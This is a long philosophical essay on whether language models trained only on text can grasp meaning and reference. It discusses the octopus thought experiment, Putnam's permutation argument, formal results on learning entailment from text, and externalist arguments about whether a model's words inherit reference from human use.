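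A defender of learning from text can object that a dictionary is a tiny and unusual sample of language. Novels, newspapers and farming manuals also mention that horses eat hay, are bigger than dogs and sometimes throw their riders. From enough text, a learner could build a detailed picture of how "horse" relates to thousands of other words. But learning more relations between words would not obviously tell the learner which animals are horses.

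### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller updated these stories for systems that learn from statistical patterns. In their version, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding patterns and learns to predict what each speaker will say. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

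At first A notices nothing. Then A asks for advice on building a catapult for coconuts or, in another version, on fighting off an angry bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will fail because it doesn't know what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to. They also say the octopus meant nothing by its earlier, more successful replies.

The prediction that A will detect the octopus's deception is the weaker part of the argument. Many fluent English speakers have no idea how to build a coconut catapult, so the test measures experience as well as understanding. Facts about bears and catapults also appear in writing. The octopus could learn only from two islanders' conversation, whereas language models trained on vast collections of text give decent advice on both subjects.

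These replies do not refute the other part of the argument. An octopus that had read every book on bears might still have nothing to connect the word "bear" to bears. Bender and Koller support this point with two more cases. In the first, a system learns from a huge collection of computer programs without ever seeing what they do when run, then has to work out their results. In the second, a system receives English text and many photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Merrill and several co-authors later studied a mathematical version of the first case, and Søgaard has argued that a machine could succeed in the second.

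### Swapping what words refer to

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the octopus's problem a mathematical form in a 1981 book, long before the octopus thought experiment was proposed. His permutation argument shows that someone can change what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates this with a model of three words and five individuals, but three objects and one relation are enough.

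Suppose a language can talk only about Lima, Quito and Bogotá, and only about which is north of which. Bogotá is north of Quito, and Quito is north of Lima. Now suppose we change what the names refer to, so that "Lima" refers to Quito, "Quito" to Bogotá and "Bogotá" to Lima. We also make the same substitutions in each pair of cities that "is north of" applies to.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
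|---|---|---|
| "Lima" | Lima | Quito |
| "Quito" | Quito | Bogotá |
| "Bogotá" | Bogotá | Lima |
| "is north of" | Bogotá to Quito, Bogotá to Lima, Quito to Lima | Lima to Bogotá, Lima to Quito, Bogotá to Quito |

"Quito is north of Lima" was true because the old relation runs from Quito to Lima. The sentence is now about Bogotá and Quito, and it stays true because the new relation runs from Bogotá to Quito. "Lima is north of Quito" was false. That sentence is now about Quito and Bogotá, and it stays false because the new relation doesn't run from Quito to Bogotá.

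The same reasoning covers every simple sentence. If π(*a*) is the city that replaces *a*, the new relation *R*\* is defined to hold between π(*a*) and π(*b*) exactly when the old relation *R* holds between *a* and *b*. The truth values of sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on those of simpler sentences, so they don't change either. "Something is north of Lima" also stays true, because any city that made it true before has a replacement that makes it true now.

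Putnam extended the argument from truth values to truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* mentions his best-known example, an interpretation on which "cat" applies to cherries. In any possible situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. If no cat is on a mat, they apply to two kinds of thing, chosen so that nothing of the first kind is on anything of the second. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in the same situations as before, although in the actual world "cat" applies to cherries.

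Neither reinterpretation changes any text, so every word keeps its frequency and its neighbours. A system that learns only from these cannot tell the two interpretations apart.

### Rabbits, spoons and natural candidates

W. V. Quine had already argued that reference remains uncertain even for someone who can see what speakers are talking about. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in the life of a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after deciding which local word means "same", and a different decision would fit a different translation of "gavagai". Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. It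 suggests that an octopus that could see would be able to rule out cherries as the referent, but perhaps not rabbit parts.

The mathematician Max Newman had made an even more sweeping objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn about the structure of the physical world from science, but not about the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that if we know only the structure, we know almost nothing. Suppose we learn only that some relation orders three things in the way that "is north of" orders the three cities. We can define a relation that orders any three things this way, even three spoons in a drawer, so we have learned only how many things there are.

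The philosopher Isaac calls it misguided to worry that matching structures need to have only their size in common. He argues that this worry comes from applying a narrow notion of isomorphism from set theory in richer settings. For example, a map of the three cities also matches the distances between them. Three spoons fit the map only if they lie the right distances apart, and inventing a relation between them does not change those distances. A system whose internal states matched the real distances between cities would therefore have learned more than the number of cities.

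The philosopher David Lewis gave Putnam a similar answer. According to a University of Manchester (2017) commentary on one of Lewis's letters, he believed that natural properties act as magnets for reference. Being a cat is a natural property, whereas being a cherry in some situations and a cat in others is not. If two interpretations make the same sentences true, the one that assigns more natural properties to the words is more likely to be correct. The shifted interpretation of the city language does badly by this standard because its version of "is north of" runs from Lima to Bogotá to Quito, which matches no obvious geographical relation.

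But naturalness doesn't always select one interpretation. If we swap Lima with Bogotá and leave Quito where it is, the new relation orders the cities Lima, Quito, Bogotá. This is the relation "is south of", which is as natural as "is north of", so in a language this small, Lewis's rule cannot distinguish the two readings. A second relation can break the tie. Quito is higher above sea level than Bogotá, which is higher than Lima. After the swap, "is higher than" would have to put Quito first, Lima second and Bogotá third, which matches neither altitude nor its reverse. A large body of text contains thousands of such relations, so a learner that prefers natural interpretations may be left with few serious alternatives.

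The permutation argument applies to people as well as to machines. If all the true sentences of English don't settle whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries, they don't settle it for an English speaker either. One reply is that cats have caused people's use of "cat". Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", since a permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Many philosophers object that causation itself connects the word to cats, whether or not anyone has a sentence to describe the connection. Putnam himself did not believe that reference is hopelessly indeterminate. As PhilPapers notes, he used the argument to reduce to absurdity metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory of the world could turn out to be false.

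If human words refer to particular things, something besides the truth of sentences helps to fix what they refer to. It may be causation, the naturalness of the candidate referents, or the history of a word. Some of the same factors might fix what a machine's words refer to. For instance, its words might inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. So the permutation argument can't show that a text-trained machine's words refer to nothing, though it does show that a learner needs some assumptions of its own to work out from text what words refer to.

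### Asking which expressions are equal

Computer programs are easier to study than English because each expression has a definite value. They also contain more clues about these values than Bender and Koller's case suggests. Programmers write tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. They mostly write tests they expect to pass, so a system could learn from these tests which expressions have the same value.

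Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could gain from clues of this sort. They generously let it choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and ask an oracle, assumed always to answer correctly, whether the expressions are equal there. The learner succeeds if it can use a finite number of answers to build representations that show which expressions are equal in any given surrounding code.

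The learner succeeds whenever the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it validly appears. Arithmetic with numerals and plus signs is an example. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+2". It stops at the first match, "4", and records that string's position in the list. The same procedure gives "1+3" the same position, so the learner can identify the two sums as equal. It does not need the information that "4" stands for a number, because the recorded position is only a label.

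Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, since a variable such as x can have different values in different places. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages that exploits this. Each language has a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Every program contains a finite number *n* and an expression, leq(), that is true if *n* is less than *M* and false otherwise. The learner has to represent leq() and the word "True" in a way that shows whether they are equal in any given program.

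Suppose that *M* is infinite and the learner asks about programs in which *n* is 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The answer is yes each time. The answers would be the same if *M* were 1,000,001, but then the expressions would differ in every program where *n* is 1,000,001 or more. However many questions the learner asks, some finite *M* just above the largest *n* it has tried would produce the same answers, so no method can succeed for every language in the family. Merrill and colleagues sketch a similar case in English, using sentences about an unspecified number.

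The proof is sound, but it supports weaker conclusions about language models than it might seem to. A human restricted to the same questions would fail too. A learner that knew *M* would succeed, and so would one that only had to handle values of *n* up to some limit, since it could repeatedly halve the range to find where the answers change. The definition of success also allows no mistakes, a standard no human speaker meets. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. They also leave open what a learner could gain from other clues, such as which true things people choose to mention.

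### Entailment from cooperative speakers

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen argued that someone could recover such relations from the probabilities of texts alone, provided that the writers followed certain rules. They treated the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true, so *x* entails *y* if the set for *y* contains the set for *x*.

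Their simplest writer is equally likely to pick any of the sentences he or she believes. In that case, *x* entails *y* exactly when the text "*x*, *y*" is as probable as the text "*x*, *x*". Suppose, for example, that a third of writers believe that John has no cat, a third that he has one and a third that he has two. A writer can say "John has a cat" or "John has two cats" if he or she believes it, and can always stop.

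Only writers who believe John has two cats can begin with "John has two cats", and they have three options at each step. The probability that a text begins with "John has two cats. John has a cat." is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and the probability that it begins with "John has two cats" twice is the same, because "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". In the other direction, the probability of "John has a cat. John has two cats." is 1/27, or about 0.04. The probability of "John has a cat" twice is higher, at 13/108, or about 0.12, because writers who believe he has one cat can say it too. Since these probabilities differ, "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats".

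Real writers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, based on Grice's principles of conversation. This speaker prefers sentences that give a listener more information and cost less effort. The listener absorbs everything at once, so repeating something conveys nothing. For such speakers, the test for whether *x* entails *y* is whether

P(*x*, then *y*) / P(*x*, then stop) = P(*y*, then *y*) / P(*y*, then stop)

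The right-hand side measures how willing speakers are to immediately repeat *y*, compared with stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as repeating *y*, so the two sides match.

The theorem is about an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting sentences in a real collection would take an impractical amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, would suffice for four-word sentences. Each further word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times GPT-3's training data. A language model can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it has never seen. In a toy language with seven expressions and three possible situations, even a simple model, which predicted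 each expression from the previous two, was better than raw counts at distinguishing entailed pairs from other pairs.

Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose that whenever two interpretations disagree about which sentences entail which, some text is more probable under one than under the other. Then text probabilities determine all the entailments, although the proof doesn't provide a method for finding them. This is compatible with the permutation argument, because Putnam's reinterpretations keep each sentence true in the same possible situations and so preserve every entailment. A perfect learner could therefore know that "A cat is on a mat" entails "Something is on a mat" without being able to tell whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries.

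### Testing entailment on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. They scored each pair of sentences by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right-hand side from the logarithm of its left-hand side. The theory predicts a score near zero when the first sentence entails the second and a higher score when it doesn't.

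The scores distinguished entailed pairs from others well above chance on four broad collections of English sentence pairs, but only when the test's sign was reversed, because entailed sentences were more probable as continuations than the theory allows. Models that were better at predicting text generally did better on the reversed test. The original version worked better on some narrower sets of examples, such as pairs where entailment depends on the words "and" and "or".

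To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in books, news, reviews and other text. Depending on the source, between about 1 sentence in 400 and 1 in 50 followed from the five sentences before it. By their estimate, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than 1 such sentence in 20,000. Of the examples they examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One Yelp reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange.

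Repetition alone did not seem to explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves only in case a listener has missed something, repeating the first sentence several times in the test should have restored the predicted direction, but it didn't. The researchers think explanations are a more likely cause. A writer who has set out the evidence can state a conclusion that would have been hard to follow without it, so entailed sentences often come at the end of an argument. The researchers admit that this doesn't yet explain why the original test works for some constructions, and that errors in the models' probabilities might have caused the reversal instead.

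The experiment is good evidence that text carries information about entailment and that models learn some of it, but weaker evidence that they have learned entailment itself. Part of the score may reflect relatedness, because an entailed sentence usually shares its topic with the sentence before it, and a shared topic alone makes a continuation more likely. The reversal also shows how much the interpretation of the results depends on assumptions about speakers. Someone who trusted the theory and had no labelled examples to check it against would have interpreted most of the results backwards. The theorem also needs a correction, since its equation can hold, or nearly hold, for some rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other.

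### Matching words with pictures

Entailment relates sentences to one another, so even perfect knowledge of it would not be enough for the octopus to work out which things are coconuts. Bender and Koller also consider a system given unlabelled photographs as well as text, but they expect it to fail when shown a photograph and asked how many of the dogs are jumping. Søgaard is more optimistic because he thinks text and pictures have similar structures that a machine could line up.

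The similarity he has in mind is between how a language model arranges words and how an image-recognition system arranges pictures. The model's vector for "dog" looks nothing like a dog, but it may be close to the vector for "wolf" and far from the one for "teapot", and the image-recognition system may arrange pictures of dogs, wolves and teapots in a similar way. If the two arrangements have the same overall shape, a program could align them to match words with pictures.

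His example is a radio with a single-pixel camera and a program that learns patterns from talk shows. The program finds that people use "violet" and "purple" in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones. Over the years, it arranges the colour words in nearly the same pattern as people perceive the colours. The camera's readings have a pattern too, so the program can match words to readings without anyone telling it that a particular reading is yellow. The method works only if the pattern is irregular. If the colours were evenly spaced around a sphere, the program could rotate one pattern against the other and find many equally good matches, just as swapping Lima and Bogotá gave a second natural reading of the city language.

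Søgaard also argues that the older thought experiments don't cut their subjects off completely from the speakers' world, since the man in the Chinese room and the octopus can both tell the time. If certain characters arrive almost only in the morning, the man could guess that they mean "morning". A few such matches would make the rest easier to work out, and some experiments that align words with images have also started from a small number of known pairs.

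This reply narrows the range of possible interpretations, but it does not refute the permutation argument. Someone could still define a contrived relation between colour words and camera readings that scrambles every colour and preserves the truth of every sentence. The program avoids these relations because it looks only for simple mappings between the two patterns. That preference for simplicity comes from the designer, not from the text, and it rules out contrived interpretations just as Lewis's natural properties do.

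In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) object that Søgaard neglects the difference between language as people use it and the inert strings of symbols in books and on hard drives. The objection has some force against the claim that a successful match amounts to understanding, but less against the claim that the match is possible, since people produced those strings while talking about the world, and their choices left patterns that a program can use.

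The radio can learn what colour words refer to without labels, but not from text alone, because it also needs the camera. The match connects words to the camera's readings, not directly to colours. Søgaard calls a connection to some representation of the world weak referential semantics, and a connection to the world itself strong referential semantics. The radio has the strong kind only if its camera readings are about the colours in front of the lens.

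## Whether a machine's words inherit reference from human use

A learner that has only text cannot tell whether "cat" refers to cats or, as in Putnam's permutation argument, to cherries. Many philosophers of language would answer that speakers do not have to work out what their words refer to. These externalists hold that a word's reference depends partly on history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If they are right, "cat" in a chatbot's reply might refer to cats simply because the people who wrote its training text were talking about cats.

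### How people pass names on

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought speakers associate a description with each name, and that the name refers to whoever fits it. "Aristotle", for example, might refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that names do not work this way, because people can refer to someone they know very little about or are badly wrong about. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which was true of many other Romans. Some think Einstein invented the atomic bomb.

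*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) gives an updated example. Martha has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. The first person to mention him to her is a conspiracy theorist, who says that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is now false, but when she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

On Kripke's account, somebody first gives a name to a person or thing, as parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace can refer to him without remembering who mentioned him, and without being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. They can do this because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to Feynman.

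Kripke added the condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears about Napoleon and names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", the aardvark's name does not refer to the emperor.

He gave a similar account of words for natural kinds. Someone might point to some samples and declare that gold is the substance that all or almost all of them are made of. "Gold" would then apply to that substance everywhere, even if nobody yet knew what distinguishes it from other yellow metals.

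### Twin Earth, elms and an ant

Putnam made a related point about substances in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. Before modern chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam argued that the word nevertheless referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people used it for. When chemists later discovered what water was made of, they did not change the meaning of the word.

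What a speaker's words refer to also depends on what other people know. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person says it. As long as some people can identify beeches, everyone else can rely on them when they use the word. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

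In his 1981 book, Putnam considered an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw anything. A passer-by could see the line as Churchill, but Putnam denied that the ant had depicted him. He thought the same would be true if the line spelled Churchill's name. An accidental resemblance to a picture or a word is not enough for representation.

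### From a logic student to a language model

The logic student in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke, has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and that sentence wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. Mandelkern and Linzen use Luke to argue that language models may be able to refer:

1. Luke can refer to Peano without having met him, knowing anything true that singles him out, or being able to tell him apart from Gödel.
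2. What connects Luke's word to Peano is its history. He got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.
3. A model's training text has a history of the same kind, because the people who wrote "Peano" in it were referring to Peano.
4. If the model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, then "Peano" in its output refers to Peano, whatever the model lacks in beliefs, experience or skill.

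Mandelkern and Linzen argue, following Kripke, that even Luke's belief that Peano was called "Peano" could be false. If Peano's contemporaries called him something else, and historians gave him the name "Peano" later, Luke would still refer to him.

The argument leaves open whether the condition in step 4 is met. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether a model belongs to our speech community, and they take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does. By itself, this evidence is weak, since an ant's trail can also look like ordinary English. But a model's output resembles human writing because the model was trained on it, whereas the ant's trail does so by accident.

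Luke also takes "Peano" to be somebody's name, which the argument does not mention. Martha does the same with "Obama", and the person who confuses elms with beeches takes "beech" to stand for some kind of tree. Kripke's and Putnam's cases show that people can refer to something without knowing much about it, but not that they can do so without taking their words to refer at all.

Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a version of this worry in terms of intentions. They reject the idea that Luke must intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since the person who fits them is Gödel. They find it more plausible that he must intend, at least implicitly, to refer to whatever "Peano" refers to in his community. Small children presumably have such intentions without being able to explain them. They say it is an open question whether a language model has such intentions.

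Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, even though he has never seen or touched anything outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, and it is natural to assume that he wants to get out and means what he writes. The example shows that reference does not require senses that reach the outside world, but it leaves open whether reference requires intentions.

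Putnam thought that a machine with only text would not refer to anything. His 1981 book describes a machine that can talk fluently about apples but has no sense organs. He admitted that it was connected to apples through its programmers, but thought the connection too weak, because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if they all ceased to exist. This test seems too strict, because people who had not heard of Peano's death in 1932 went on talking about him in the same way and could still refer to him. The test also no longer applies to many AI systems, because a model that can use a camera or search the web could find out that apples had disappeared.

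### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

If Kripke's condition applies to every speaker, and language models have no intentions, the names they use do not refer. Koch accepts for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, but argues that the names they use refer anyway.

Koch points out that people say most names automatically, without forming an intention about reference each time. Once a speaker has learned a name, he argues, it is enough that the speaker does not intend to use it differently. A system without intentions meets that requirement.

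Learning the name is harder, because something has to connect the learner's future use of it with other people's past use. An intention can do this in people. Koch thinks the training process does it in a language model, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark. In Koch's view, a system built so that such cases do not arise fulfills that purpose without an intention.

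Koch argues this only for proper names and paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to anything of the same kind as certain samples. Such terms include words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "tiger" and "electron", and some words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball).

Koch also considers a rival to Kripke's account, the philosopher Gareth Evans's proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. Polo and those who followed him presumably intended to use the name as others did, so on a simple reading of Kripke it should still refer to the mainland. On Evans's account it refers to the island, which is now the main source of that information. Evans was thinking of people's beliefs, but Koch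 suggests that a model's statistical data about the words around a name could play the same role, since those data come from texts written by people who had such beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a problem for this kind of view. Millions of men are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of a model's data about the name, then the model would seem to refer to him even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. A defender could answer that the relevant data are those about this particular conversation, but then the history of the name no longer determines the reference by itself. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is more sympathetic to the view but makes a similar point. He accepts that inherited chains can connect a model's words to the world, but thinks that they do not explain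 how it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that words have a literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. To support the first claim, they describe Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that her statement was false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention, even though another interpretation fitted the situation better.

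Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several other examples. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" does not make clear who was wearing the glasses, or whose glasses they were. Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is tall for his age but short for a human being, so whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on the comparison the speaker has in mind. A Canadian may use "boot" for footwear, while a British speaker may use it for the luggage compartment of a car. They then argue more generally that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so even an apparently unambiguous word needs intentions to connect it to the conventions of one of them.

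Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" might mean the fruit or the bird. They cite research on BERT, an early language model from Google, whose internal vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. The surrounding text also often shows which sense is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever sense is meant. That is true of the model's initial vector, but later processing changes it to fit the context, which is how the clusters arise.

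Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intentions may also apply to models. To avoid excluding children, they do not require speakers to think about communication or linguistic conventions. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she says it. By this standard, a model would have the right kind of intention if an internal state that represented the animal explained why the model printed "bat".

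Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such states, because training rewards them only for predicting tokens. They add that the same type of network could process protein sequences, or the brain activity of a fish, and would have no way of knowing what its data were. But the fact that a network could have learned from other data does not settle what it learned from English. A child who understands English could have grown up speaking Japanese instead, and still understands English. So their argument depends on what models represent internally, and settling that requires evidence about particular models.

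### Wheeler's appeal to designers

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that chatbots produce true and false sentences but rejects his explanation. According to Wheeler, training does not connect a model to the writers of its texts the way conversation connects speakers. The texts only provide data about which words follow which, and counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would not put someone in conversation with Kant.

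The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model uses the words it was trained on, whereas the person counting does not use the count to write new sentences with "and". Some of Wheeler's evidence about training is also weak. He cites ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, though he says it cannot observe its own workings and bases its answers on published documents.

Wheeler proposes instead that a chatbot's words refer because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can state a truth although it has no intentions, since its makers designed it to report the temperature. Wheeler also describes a bank that sends automated messages to him and his son, who are both called Samuel and share an email account. Each "Samuel" refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. He thinks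 the shared intentions of the bank, its customers and the system's designers are enough to determine which one the name refers to.

On this view, how a machine came to exist still matters. Suppose an exact copy of a trained language model came together by chance in a swamp. Wheeler thinks its words would be neither true nor false, even if it produced the same sentences as the original. The copy would have no designers, and nobody's writing would have shaped it.

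Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object to explanations that rely on creators' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are. If both models generate the same text, it seems odd that only the chatbot's text means anything. A defender of Wheeler could accept this result and compare the second model to a device that came about by accident and always shows "70.3 F", which would not be reporting the temperature. But the second model also learned from human writing, and if that history is enough to make its words refer, the designers' purpose isn't needed.

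### Water but not oxygen

Even for human words, history may not explain as much as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest. They say "water" refers to H2O on Earth because H2O is in the word's history and XYZ is not. In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply published in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag (2025) argues that this is only part of the explanation.

An explanation usually accounts for why one thing happened rather than another. Ostertag uses the example of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get. Only about one in ten of them do, so untreated syphilis does not fully explain why John has paresis. But if John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, it helps explain why he has paresis and they do not. Similarly, the history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because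 wherever there has been water, there has been oxygen too.

An account based on history alone was supposed to avoid considering what speakers mean, and appealing to experts doesn't let it do so. Such an account might say that "water" refers to H2O because chemists use the word only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and what they mean varies even at work. A chemist who wants a warm water bath needs something made mostly of H2O, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may need something more specific. We can pick out the relevant uses only by considering what the chemists mean.

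Ostertag's objection works against the view that causal history alone determines reference, but less clearly against the view that a machine's words can refer. People have somehow settled that "water" refers to a liquid and not to one of the elements in it, and a child who learns the word does not have to settle this again. Perhaps a machine doesn't either. The objection would exclude machines if everyone who borrows a word needed to intend to keep its reference, as Kripke thought. Ostertag accepts that if borrowing takes no such intention, or if models can have one, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring. He doubts that either condition holds.

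### Words without an object at the end of the chain

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples come from a narrow part of the vocabulary. We can trace "Peano" to a man and "water" to a liquid, but it is hard to find a similar source for "democracy" or "love". Baggio and Murphy think that such words lead back to concepts in people's minds. "Here" and "us" raise a different problem, because what they refer to depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind. A language model has no obvious location that "here" could refer to.

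Koch's claim covers only names and paradigm terms, so it avoids most of these examples. A person's "here" refers to a place because the person is there, not because earlier speakers used the word for the same place, so a model's difficulty with "here" gives us no reason to doubt its use of "Peano".

Baggio and Murphy also reject externalism about human language. As internalists, they explain meaning by how the mind organises information, and they think that people, rather than words, refer to things. They ask us to imagine John and James hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Baggio and Murphy argue that no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so these sentences reflect how people think more than how the world is. An externalist could reply that there were two events, John's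 chase of James and James's chase of John.

If only people refer, then strictly speaking "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia does not refer either, although its author used the word to refer to Peano. Baggio and Murphy still want to say that a model is mistaken if it writes that Peano taught in Bologna, when he taught in Turin. They suggest that a model's text can be about the same subject as a human's, even if neither the model nor its words refer to anything. For someone checking whether an AI summary of research on electrons is accurate, it makes little difference whether "electron" refers to electrons or the text is merely about them.

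They also consider a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, and think it obvious that we could learn nothing about reference from its output. Externalists can agree, because the trails would have no history connecting them to Peano. The model's "Peano" would therefore not refer to him, even if it produced the same sentences as a model trained on Wikipedia.

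### A library that passes on meaning

A photocopier has no intentions, but it can produce words that refer. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant to copy the page.

They use this example to develop a view they call bibliotechnism. It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library. Libraries help people store and find knowledge but do not have ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish between basic meaning, which words have when someone with beliefs, desires and intentions produces them, and derivative meaning, which words get from other words that someone has already written. According to bibliotechnism, a model's words have only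 derivative meaning.

Unlike a photocopier, which reproduces whole sentences, a language model writes new ones. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks words at random from human texts and copies them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but the output is almost always gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think that even if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", this would not be a meaningful sentence, because the word order would be accidental and nothing in the process would connect the words to one another in the right way.

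Another program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with one from a different text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even though perhaps nobody has ever thought it before. The sentence gets its structure from one text and the reference of its name from another.

Language models can write new sentences without keeping the structure of any particular existing one. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these sentences inherit meaning because training makes the models sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Being grammatical does not make text intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test is to consider different training data. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, but it would presumably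 produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish instead.

Baggio and Murphy, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, object that models process tokens rather than words as such, and tokens can split words in odd places. One OpenAI tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This seems not to matter, because a photocopier responds to patches of light and dark rather than to words, yet the words on its copies still refer.

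Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the test for sensitivity. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced texts with the same statistics as ours, a model would learn exactly the same things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

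But speakers of English\* would understand its texts perfectly well, so the example changes what the texts mean without making them unintelligible. A photocopier would also copy a page of English\* just as it copies a page of English, and each copy would still mean what its original meant. Externalists expect this, since speakers on Twin Earth have the same beliefs as we do but use "water" to refer to something else.

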